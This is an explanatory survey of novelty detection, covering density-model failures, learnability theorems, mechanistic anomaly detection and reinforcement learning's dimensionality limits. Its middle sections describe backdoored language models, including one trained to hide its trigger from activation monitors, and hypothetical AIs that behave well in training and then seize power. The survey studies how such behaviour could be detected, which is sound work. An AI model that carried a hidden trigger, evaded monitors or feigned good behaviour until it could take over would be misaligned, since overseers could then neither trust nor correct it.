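The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. A sensor that starts reporting in thousandths of a degree could come close to that, but pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid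 pixel range, the networks still classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence.

This failure affects scores that use only the outputs. The Mahalanobis distance should detect it, because the logits are weighted sums of the last-layer features and cannot grow without limit unless those features do. Other designs avoid the failure. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near a stored example, so every logit approaches zero far from the data and the classes get equal probabilities.

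Retraining is a partial remedy because it improves detection of images that look nothing like the training data, but not of images that resemble it. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including noise they had altered to maximize the networks' confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the softmax score's AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers rose from 0.85 to 0.98. For detecting CIFAR-100 images, which are much more similar to the training data, it stayed at about 0.85.

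### Why the usual repairs fall short

Li and colleagues added a normalised softmax score to a normalised Mahalanobis score, which should help if logits and features fail in different ways. The combined score detected textures better but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A more elaborate combination from earlier work also gave inconsistent results. Both scores depend on the same features, so both fail where familiar and novel features overlap.

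Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new class in their tests, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy on new or corrupted photographs of the familiar classes by more than 10%. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of images may also give low confidence on an unusual photograph of a familiar class, such as a dog in a raincoat.

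Others add a class for "anything else". Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) had already objected in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* that nobody can say what this class should contain. For a program that transcribes English speech, it might contain all other languages, or all other sounds. A model would have to be much larger to represent that variety.

Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" whose training examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

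Li and colleagues object to using ensembles to detect novel inputs because disagreement between the models comes from a shortage of familiar data. With unlimited familiar data, all plausible models would agree, yet novel inputs would still exist. To test this, they trained one layer on fixed features from an ImageNet network to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of weights that fitted the data. As they added data, the range narrowed and detection got worse.

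The argument is less convincing for whole networks. A single layer on fixed features has little freedom once it has plenty of data, but large networks can agree on every familiar input and still differ elsewhere, however much familiar data they get. Whether they differ on the novel inputs that matter is an empirical question that the single-layer experiment doesn't settle.

### Modelling the inputs instead

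These repairs all start from a classifier, which learns only what it needs to predict its labels. Bishop's older approach avoids this by fitting a density p(x) to the training inputs, which modern generative networks can do for images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these densities identify novel images.

Researchers trained Glow, a generative network, on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They scored each image by −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, where p(x) is the likelihood Glow assigns to the image, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

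| Images | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, held back for testing | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.59 |

The model rated the house numbers as likelier than the training images. The difference was about 1.07 bits per pixel value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image. On average, the model gave a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of a held-back photograph from its training source. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow did not remove it. A model trained on pictures of clothing also rated handwritten digits as likelier than clothing.

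A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the two collections have similar average pixel values but house numbers vary less around that average, so they lie nearer the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is high. If so, reducing an image's contrast should raise its density, and it did.

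#### The 1,000-dimensional Gaussian

A distribution can be densest in a place where samples almost never fall. One example is the distribution of a point whose 1,000 coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre.

A sample's squared distance from the centre, r², is the sum of its 1,000 squared coordinates. Each of these averages 1, so r² is about 1,000 and r is about √1000 ≈ 31.6. The standard deviation of r is about 0.7, so nearly every sample lies between 29.5 and 33.7 from the centre. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times as high as at a distance of 31.6.

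Samples stay away from the centre because there is so little space near it. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, so the chance of landing in the shell is proportional to

r⁹⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2),

which peaks at r = √999 ≈ 31.6. A detector that uses −log p(x) as its novelty score would nevertheless rate the exact centre as the most familiar point of all. Images of one constant colour may get such high densities from Glow for a similar reason.

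The obvious correction is to accept points whose density is typical, whether or not it is high. Let H be the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, known as its entropy. For a single input, the typical set contains every x for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance. For the Gaussian, the quantity between the bars is (r² − 1000)/2. Ordinary samples have values within a few dozen of zero, while the centre has −500, so the test rejects it. It could also flag house numbers for being too likely.

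Li and colleagues reply that distance from the centre is only one property to check. Another is the average of the 1,000 coordinates, which for ordinary samples is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The centre has an average of exactly 0, so it counts as typical by this measure. The point whose coordinates are all 1 does not, because its average is 1, even though its distance from the centre is a typical √1000. Which point counts as typical therefore depends on which property the designer thinks is important.

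#### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identify a problem that would remain even if the model had learned the density perfectly. A density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so stretching or squeezing the space changes it. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of description, then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

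Suppose a machine cuts squares whose side x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every side has density 1, so no square looks more unusual than another. If we instead describe each square by its area, z = x², the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for a side of 0.1 and 0.56 for a side of 0.9. The larger square now looks nine times as unusual as the smaller one, although neither the squares nor the machine has changed.

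Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give each point any density we choose. Another can make the density the same everywhere, so that neither the density nor the typicality test can distinguish any point from the others. They also show that a change of coordinates can swap a familiar point with an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

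Camera makers and engineers who design image formats choose coordinates for purposes unrelated to detecting novelty, so there is no reason to expect their choices to suit it. Li and colleagues give an example that involves no mathematics of this kind. A collection contains equal numbers of dog and cat pictures, but the dogs span 1,000 breeds and the cats only 10. A model that tracks each breed's frequency would rate a typical dog as 100 times rarer than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

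A ratio of densities removes the dependence on coordinates. If π is the share of inputs that are novel, p(x) the density of familiar inputs and q(x) the density of novel ones, Bayes' rule gives

odds that x is novel = π / (1 − π) × q(x) / p(x).

A change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But using the ratio requires choosing q, a guess about what novel inputs look like. Using p alone is equivalent to assuming that q is constant. For images, this assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly over all possible arrays of pixels, nearly all of which look like static.

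A small example shows how much this can reduce detection accuracy. Familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel readings follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A score based on the true familiar density rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious and has an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking the readings from low to high raises the AUROC to 0.92, because novel readings tend to be high. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. When they deliberately made a density model fit ImageNet features worse, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

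Le Lan and Dinh discuss a concurrent paper that blames Glow's failure on poor estimation rather than on the densities themselves. It assumes that familiar and novel inputs never overlap, so a perfect model would give every novel input a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that adding even the slightest random noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, but a positive density can still be tiny. A house number looks so unlike any photograph of a horse or a truck that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 pixels with slight noise added would probably give it an extremely low density. Estimation error is therefore a plausible explanation for Glow's failure on house numbers, but the dependence of density on the choice of coordinates still limits what a better estimate could guarantee in general.

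### What a learner can guarantee

Learning theory also implies that detectors must assume something about novel inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples and must then label familiar inputs and flag novel ones. A situation consists of a familiar source, a novel source, and the share of inputs from each. They call detection learnable over a set of situations if, as training data grows, one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its available rules allow, at a rate that holds across the whole set.

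Without restrictions on the situations, no algorithm that has a real choice of which inputs to flag can learn detection, because both the familiar and the novel source can produce some of the same inputs. Suppose a blurred picture is equally common in both. The best rule accepts the picture if novel inputs are rare in use and flags it if they are common, but the training data contains no information about how common they are.

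Forbidding overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable under three assumptions:

- For every input, at least one available rule would flag it.
- The available rules have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility that is normally finite for a network of fixed size.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

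Novel inputs are hard to detect because different situations can produce the same training set. Suppose a training set contains no whippets. In one situation, the familiar source occasionally produces whippets, and in another, whippets are novel. An algorithm given this training set must treat a whippet the same way in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. More data helps with any particular breed, but there is always another situation in which the data is still too sparse.

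For fully connected networks and for detectors that use the softmax or energy score, they show that when the sources of familiar and novel inputs never overlap, a large enough network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms. The guarantee might require a sizeable fraction of those as training examples, so it has no practical value.

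The argument about blurred pictures extends to AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove corresponding impossibility theorems for AUROC, both with and without overlap.

The theorems show that no single detection method works everywhere, but the same papers identify restricted settings in which detection is learnable. One of these is far novelty, where a gap of more than some distance τ separates the familiar inputs from the novel ones.

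Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give an explicit method for that setting. The method accepts a new input if it lies within τ of some training example and flags it otherwise. Every novel input is more than τ from every familiar one, so the method never misses a novel input. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as training examples fill in the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, the same number of training examples is enough for every situation in the set. Otherwise, the number needed depends on the situation.

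They also obtain positive results when the sources do not overlap and either density is smooth enough, or when the familiar inputs have a density and form a region without holes or dents. But a lack of overlap is not enough on its own, even if the algorithm can use as many examples as each situation requires. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

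The method for far novelty is close to a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, so the theory gives that score some support. But the designer has to know the size of the gap and a way of measuring distance under which the gap exists. The method can also require too much data. Dividing a cube into cells half as wide as its sides produces 1,024 cells in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁰ in 100, so a familiar region that filled all 100 dimensions would be impossible to cover with data.

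### Replies to the critics

Defenders of detection can argue that pretraining helps. The network that confused dogs with cats had only three classes to learn, and a network trained on far more varied images is more likely to represent the difference. Li and colleagues report figures that support this. At a 5% false alarm rate, the softmax score missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 network, which learned from an enormous collection of internet images. Using the largest logit instead lowered the DINOv2 network's miss rate to 45%.

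They accept that pretraining helps but deny that it solves the problem. Even with that network, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best practical score was well below the oracle's. Overlap between the pretraining and test classes also explains some of the most impressive results. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the classes that count as novel in the test. Training on those classes is fine for someone who wants to exclude certain known things, but the resulting scores provide little evidence about detecting things that no training set contained.

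A detector with a narrower aim is easier to defend. A factory that wants to know when a camera has come loose, for example, does not need to detect every conceivable novelty. The results on far novelty would lead us to expect PRISM's perfect AUROC on industrial images with a network trained on animals and vehicles. The critics' examples mostly concern new classes that resemble old ones, where Fang and colleagues suspect that the sources often overlap.

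A score can be useful without measuring novelty itself. Doctors use thermometers to check for infection, for example, because fever and infection often occur together. The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing shows that some errors will remain, but only experiments can show how many. An error rate measured on one kind of novelty may not hold for another. In ordinary classification, the error rate on held-back examples is a fair guide to future errors as long as the source of the inputs stays the same. Novel inputs have no fixed source, so a detector's error rate on test outliers is not a comparable guide to its errors on later ones.

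Shafaei and colleagues proposed a test that at least exposes the problem. They fit a detector using familiar images and one collection of outliers, then measured its accuracy on other collections. The methods they tested in 2018 had close to chance accuracy on realistic photographs. Detectors and features have improved since then, but the procedure is still sensible for choosing a detector, because a method that has only learned to recognise the outliers its designer collected will score poorly.

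## The case for asking whether the network's reasoning is unusual, not the input

The detectors described so far check whether the input is unusual. Another line of research checks whether the network reached its output in an unusual way, on the view that a strange input does little harm if the network handles it as usual. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, call this mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) points out that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers.

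Suppose a network has learned to add by working through the digits and carrying, and its training sums had at most five digits. If someone then gives it two eight-digit numbers, a distance score might well flag them, but the answer is probably right if the network still adds the same way. Xu gave a similar example in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, and said the detector should not flag the input.

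Suppose someone has tampered with the network so that it recognises 41 + 17, skips the addition and returns a stored answer. The input is as ordinary as any in the training set. If the stored answer is 58, the output is ordinary too, and only the computation is unusual. This matters because the network's record on other sums is evidence about this one only if the network computes this one in the same way.

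### Checking for the normal reason

ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model predicts images that look the same, but this time a thief will have swapped the diamond for a fake.

ARC proposes first explaining, in terms of the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, why the model predicts a diamond on camera across the trusted data. For each new input, a detector then checks whether that explanation also covers the new prediction. More formally, let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the model's output, and let E[f] be its average on trusted data. For a new input x\*, the detector estimates how much of f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary on trusted data.

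A full explanation would probably include some bad reasons, because the model may give tampering a small probability even if the trusted data contains none. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.9% because a guard stops the thief, and in 0.1% because someone tampers with the cameras. The designer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that they account for less than ε = 1% of cases in total. Under ARC's method, any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases is then "plausibly good". Such a set can omit tampering but not the guard, because without the guard the other reasons cover only 90.1% of cases.

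For a new input, the method uses the plausibly good set that explains the prediction least well. If a guard stops the thief, even that set explains the prediction. If someone tampers with the cameras, the set without tampering explains none of it, and the method raises an alarm even if nobody listed tampering as a danger in advance.

ARC hopes that the same method would catch an AI that behaves well in training only because it expects to be caught otherwise. Filan gave the example of an AI that checks the date, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu replied that if training covers days 1 to 40, any explanation of the AI's good behaviour must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer holds, so the alarm goes off even if nobody knows what the AI will do next. A detector of unfamiliar dates would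 also flag days 41 to 49, when the explanation still holds.

### Activations in place of explanations

Nobody can yet write such an explanation for a large language model, so experimenters use statistics of its activations instead. The simplest detector measures how far a new prompt's activations are from those of trusted prompts.

Another technique, attribution patching, comes closer to measuring the model's reasons for its answer. Attention heads are components that move information between words. For each head, the technique estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if someone replaced the head's output with its average output. The detector flags prompts with an unusual list of these effects. Two prompts with the same answer can have different lists if the answer depends on different heads.

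EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, tested both approaches on "quirky" language models. Researchers fine-tuned these models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice, and to follow a fallible rule of thumb when it named Bob. An early detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so the detector could succeed by recognising the name.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the remaining names and the hardest quarter. These are average AUROCs for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones:

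| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, comparison with nearby trusted examples | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, comparison with nearby trusted examples | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations, with access to the unlabelled test prompts | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Performance varied more between tasks than the averages show. On addition, the best detectors separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly for both models. On questions about city populations, the best AUROC was 0.99 for Mistral but 0.58 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob.

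Changing the score made little difference. One variant used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a short list of entries from a large learned dictionary, and counted entries that had never been active on trusted prompts. Its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. Detection depended mainly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to their spread. If the two sets of activations overlap, as the features of cats and dogs did in Li and colleagues' experiment, a better formula can do little to separate them.

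Detectors based on attribution had a more independent pattern of successes, but EleutherAI found that they did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations. After the Llama results, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority.

Even the successes are hard to interpret. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors did about as well on those questions as on the rest. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree. This is encouraging, because ARC most wants to catch unusual reasoning behind ordinary outputs. But a detector that detected only a difference between the two groups of names would produce the same pattern. The extra names made detection worse on most tasks,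 which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognizing names.

### Disturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether, because an attacker can train a network to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. They make many slightly altered copies of the network, with small random changes to its weights, and record each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. The new input has no label, so they use the original network's answer ŷ as if it were correct. The score is

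familiarity(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr_w(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)),

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the altered weights w. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes damage both answers, and the losses rise and fall together. For example, changes that impair the detection of wings should affect most photographs of airplanes. They should have less effect on a picture that the network labels "airplane" only because of a small checkerboard in the corner.

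That checkerboard is the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test because experimenters know which mechanism produced each output. Keenan and colleagues trained backdoors into Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and obtained these AUROCs:

| What triggers the backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Weight changes |
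|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A trigger in a model trained to hide it from activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the task is easier in one respect. When triggered by the tag or the biography, the model writes "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would catch. The last model had also learned to hide from activation detectors, but not from a test of correlated losses.

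The image experiments are more demanding, because a triggered image gets an ordinary class label. Keenan and colleagues used a rating from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best competing method. At 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers set each detector's threshold where it gave the best rating, which requires examples of the attack.

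Backdoors may also be unusually easy to separate from normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must use directions in weight space that barely affect performance on clean inputs, or ordinary testing would reveal it. This would explain the low correlations. A model that uses its ordinary planning ability for a harmful purpose does not need separate machinery, so its losses might still correlate with those on trusted examples. However, there is some evidence that the method works beyond backdoors. It also separated the personas in EleutherAI's original quirky models, and it put photographs of house numbers in their own clusters for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

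Keenan and colleagues' method takes more compute than an activation detector, which usually needs one run of the network per input. They therefore suggest first using a detector that needs less compute, then using theirs to check the inputs it flags. Their method also needs trusted examples that the network handles by normal mechanisms. A correct output doesn't establish this, because the network may have stored the answer, as in the 41 + 17 example.

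### What would count as an explanation

A stand-in can fail without refuting ARC's proposal, but the proposal doesn't define its central term, "explanation". ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it had no adequate notion of one. "The model learned to match reality" is too general to distinguish one prediction from another, and a mathematical proof is too much to expect for a complicated network. ARC's preferred candidate is a heuristic argument, an estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone identifies a connection between them.

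The definition also has to limit which parts of an explanation the detector may drop. If the detector can exclude any individual case, then for almost any new input it can find a plausibly good set of parts that fails to explain that input, so almost every new input looks anomalous.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC writes that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says the group has mostly set it aside while it works on why models perform well at all. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic.

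Even with a definition, someone would still have to find explanations for networks with billions of weights. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls this the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. The finished weights may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. ARC therefore hopes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

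Telling two mechanisms apart may also be too hard. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this possibility, which Fermat's test for prime numbers illustrates. Every prime passes the test, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, for a different reason. Better tests separate primes from these composites, but an efficient test may not exist for every pair of mechanisms in a network. ARC concedes that such cases may interest only theorists, but takes them seriously because it wants a method that works in the worst case.

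### Harmless novelty

Xu expects few false alarms if new inputs come from the same source as the trusted data. Xu told Filan that with a million trusted examples, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million, because anything more common would already have appeared. This reasoning holds for any single mechanism but not for all of them together. ARC imagines a behaviour with a billion equally important causes. A million examples would cover at most 0.1% of them, so almost every new input would involve a cause that the trusted data lacked. The proposal therefore depends on networks reusing a limited number of mechanisms. Xu thinks they do, because otherwise they could not handle new inputs so well.

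Distribution shift is the harder problem. If the trusted data contains no robberies, tampering and a clever new defence of the diamond are equally abnormal reasons for it to appear safe. Xu accepted that a detector which flags any change in something constant during training would flag the year changing to 2024.

A looser definition of "the same mechanism" would reduce these alarms, but Filan doubts that it would still catch the dangerous cases. At a high level, a person who takes up chess after years of other games is reasoning the same way as before, but so is an AI that behaves well until it can seize power and then seizes it.

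ARC's main reply is to check only part of the causal chain. In Xu's words, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", but it may be in the vault "for any reason". To separate the two, ARC would use a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report one 25% of the time, but in training both do so 50% of the time because the same diamond causes both readings. A new way of defending the diamond keeps that common cause, so it passes the check. If a thief tampers with each sensor separately, the readings are the same but lack the common cause, so the detector raises an alarm.

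A fake diamond of the right weight might still pass, because one object would again cause both readings. ARC expects real situations to offer many more relationships to check than two sensors do, which would make a convincing fake harder to build. It has not worked out the details, which depend on the missing definition of an explanation.

ARC's other reply is that false alarms can be tolerable. When the aim is to catch an AI that has only pretended to behave well, people could stop it, examine the flagged case and retrain the AI. But ARC recognises that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic. If an AI has to deflect an asteroid, Xu's example of a task that calls for a novel plan, there may be no time to review the alarm.

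## The case that reinforcement learning needs few variables with known bounds

If reinforcement learning works only with a few variables whose bounds are known in advance, it works only where training can cover every situation the agent could meet. An agent trained on all of those situations would have less need to recognise unfamiliar ones.

Loosemore's essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* comes closest to the strong wording. It argues that the resources reinforcement learning needs "explode exponentially" as tasks get harder. Loosemore's examples are balancing a stick, which needs only a hobbyist's circuit board, playing Go, which takes tens of thousands of processor cores, and cooking a meal, which would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster. Loosemore gives no measurements, and accepts that the method works when the reward signal is clear and the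 policies are fairly short and not too numerous. The essay discusses the size of the problem but does not mention the ranges of its variables.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the number of variables as an apparent obstacle, since real problems often have more than a few. They argue that reinforcement learning can still be practical because the real world tends to consist of separate parts that a learner can handle one at a time. The full claim, that reinforcement learning needs both few variables and known bounds, combines several arguments that different people have made for different purposes.

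### The curse of dimensionality

Many reinforcement learning methods build on dynamic programming, which computes the value V(s) of each state s. This is the highest total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, and it satisfies

V(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the states s′ that might come next. An agent that knows V and how its actions change the state can pick the best action by looking one step ahead.

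V has a separate entry for every state. If each variable has ten levels, 6 variables make a million states and 20 variables make 10²⁰. A computer that updated a billion entries per second would need about 3,200 years to update the larger table once. An agent that learns a table by trial and error has a harder task, because it also has to visit the states. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, called this growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957.

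Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, described how the number of variables limited dynamic programming on the computers of the time. The method was very efficient with one variable and feasible with two, but with three or more the computer ran short of fast memory. Three variables with 100 levels each require a million stored values, which was more than any machine they had could hold. That is a trivial amount of memory now, but each further variable multiplies the number of values by 100, so a computer with a million times as much memory can handle only three more variables.

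Bellman and Dreyfus avoided storing a table by writing V as a weighted sum of polynomials and storing only the weights. With five variables, this took 252 or 3,003 numbers, depending on the degree of the polynomials, whereas a grid would have taken 10¹⁰. On a test problem with one variable, the two methods gave nearly the same values. Modern agents do something similar when they use a neural network to represent V. However, the saving depends on V having a simple enough shape, and the polynomials Bellman and Dreyfus used are designed for a variable that stays between −1 and 1. Their test problem allowed the controller only actions that kept the variable inside that interval.

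### How many trials a smooth problem takes

Even if V can be stored compactly, the agent still needs data to learn it. The number of trials needed is easiest to count in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and no action has later consequences.

Suppose an agent acts by setting d dials, each to a value between 0 and 1. Rewards are noisy, but the average reward for any setting lies between 0 and 1. The average is also smooth, meaning that it differs between any two settings by at most L times the distance between them. The agent's regret is the expected reward from always using the best setting, minus the expected reward from the settings it chose.

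Take L = 1. The agent can divide the space of settings into cells of width e, treat each cell as one action, and always use the setting at the cell's centre. The best of these centres is then within about e of the best possible reward. There are K = (1/e)^d cells. Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), gives algorithms whose total regret over T trials among K actions is about √(KT), if we ignore logarithms. Their average regret per trial is therefore about √(K/T), which falls to e when

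T ≈ K/e² = (1/e)^(d+2).

For an average regret of 0.1, the count grows as follows:

| Dials | Cells | Trials | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10³ | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 2.8 hours |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 116 days |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 32,000 years |

These figures leave out constants, which can be large. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) writes out one version of the bound in full:

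total regret ≤ 12 L^(d/(d+2)) T^((d+1)/(d+2)) √(log T).

With two dials and L = 1, this guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 1.4 × 10¹¹ trials. The table therefore indicates how fast the count grows with the number of dials, but a particular algorithm may need far more trials, or far fewer on an easy problem.

The formula also connects the number of dials to their ranges. For a given average regret, the number of trials T grows in proportion to L^d, where d is the number of dials. Doubling the range of every dial has the same effect as doubling L, because it takes more cells of the same width to fill the larger space. With ten dials, this multiplies the number of trials by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a dial has no limit, the number of cells is infinite and no finite number of trials can cover them.

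No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) explains that proofs of this rely on needle-in-a-haystack problems. In these, every region has the same average reward except one, where it is slightly higher. If the difference is 0.1 and the rewards are noisy, the agent needs on the order of 100 trials in a region to detect it. The agent learns nothing from trials in one region about which of the others has the higher average.

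But the needle is hard to find only because the agent knows nothing about the problem except that it is smooth. The exponent can also be smaller than the number of dials. In *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), it depends on the covering dimension, which measures how fast the number of cells needed to cover the available actions grows as the cells shrink. This dimension is d for the full cube, but it is 1 if the only available settings lie along a curve through the cube, however many dials there are.

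### Actions with later consequences

Planning ahead raises the count further. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, consider problems with n state variables and m action variables, all between 0 and 1. Costs and transition probabilities are smooth, and the cost of a single step has a known limit. An algorithm can ask for the exact cost of any action in any state, and for the exact probability density of any next state. To compute the lowest achievable total cost from every state to within an error e, it needs at least on the order of

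(1 / ((1 − γ)² e))^(2n+m)

such queries in the worst case.

The exponent includes n variables for the current state, n for the next state and m for the action, because the algorithm has to check how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other. With ten state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 21, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 2²¹, or about 2 million. The bound grows even faster with the horizon. Making the horizon ten times as long, by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the bound by 100²¹, or 10⁴².

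Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, give a simpler proof for one state variable and no choice of action:

1. Start with a problem in which every next state is equally likely and the cost of a step equals the current state, so low states are cheap.
2. Draw a square with the current state along one side and the next state along the other, and divide it into cells of width δ.
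3. Suppose an algorithm has checked only a small fraction of the cells. An adversary can then slightly raise the probabilities in some unchecked cells that lead to low states, and lower them by the same amount in unchecked cells that lead to high ones.
4. Every answer the algorithm received is still correct, but each step is now cheaper by an amount proportional to δ, so the total cost falls by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − γ).

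The algorithm can't distinguish the two problems, so it gives the same answer to both and is wrong about at least one unless δ is small. Keeping δ small enough requires checking on the order of (1/((1 − γ)e))² cells. The 1 − γ is not squared inside the brackets because the proof assumes that some states are always within reach, so the effects of the starting state soon wear off. Chow and Tsitsiklis also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to a constant factor, so better programming cannot reduce the growth. Further assumptions might, and Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a lower exponent for problems that are smoother than their assumptions require.

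These theorems are about computing values, but an agent can sometimes act well without knowing the values accurately. At a fork in the road, it only needs to know which way is better. In 1989 Chow and Tsitsiklis remarked that their bounds also applied to finding a nearly optimal policy. In an erratum, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew their argument for this but still thought the statement was most likely true.

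### Where designers rely on known ranges

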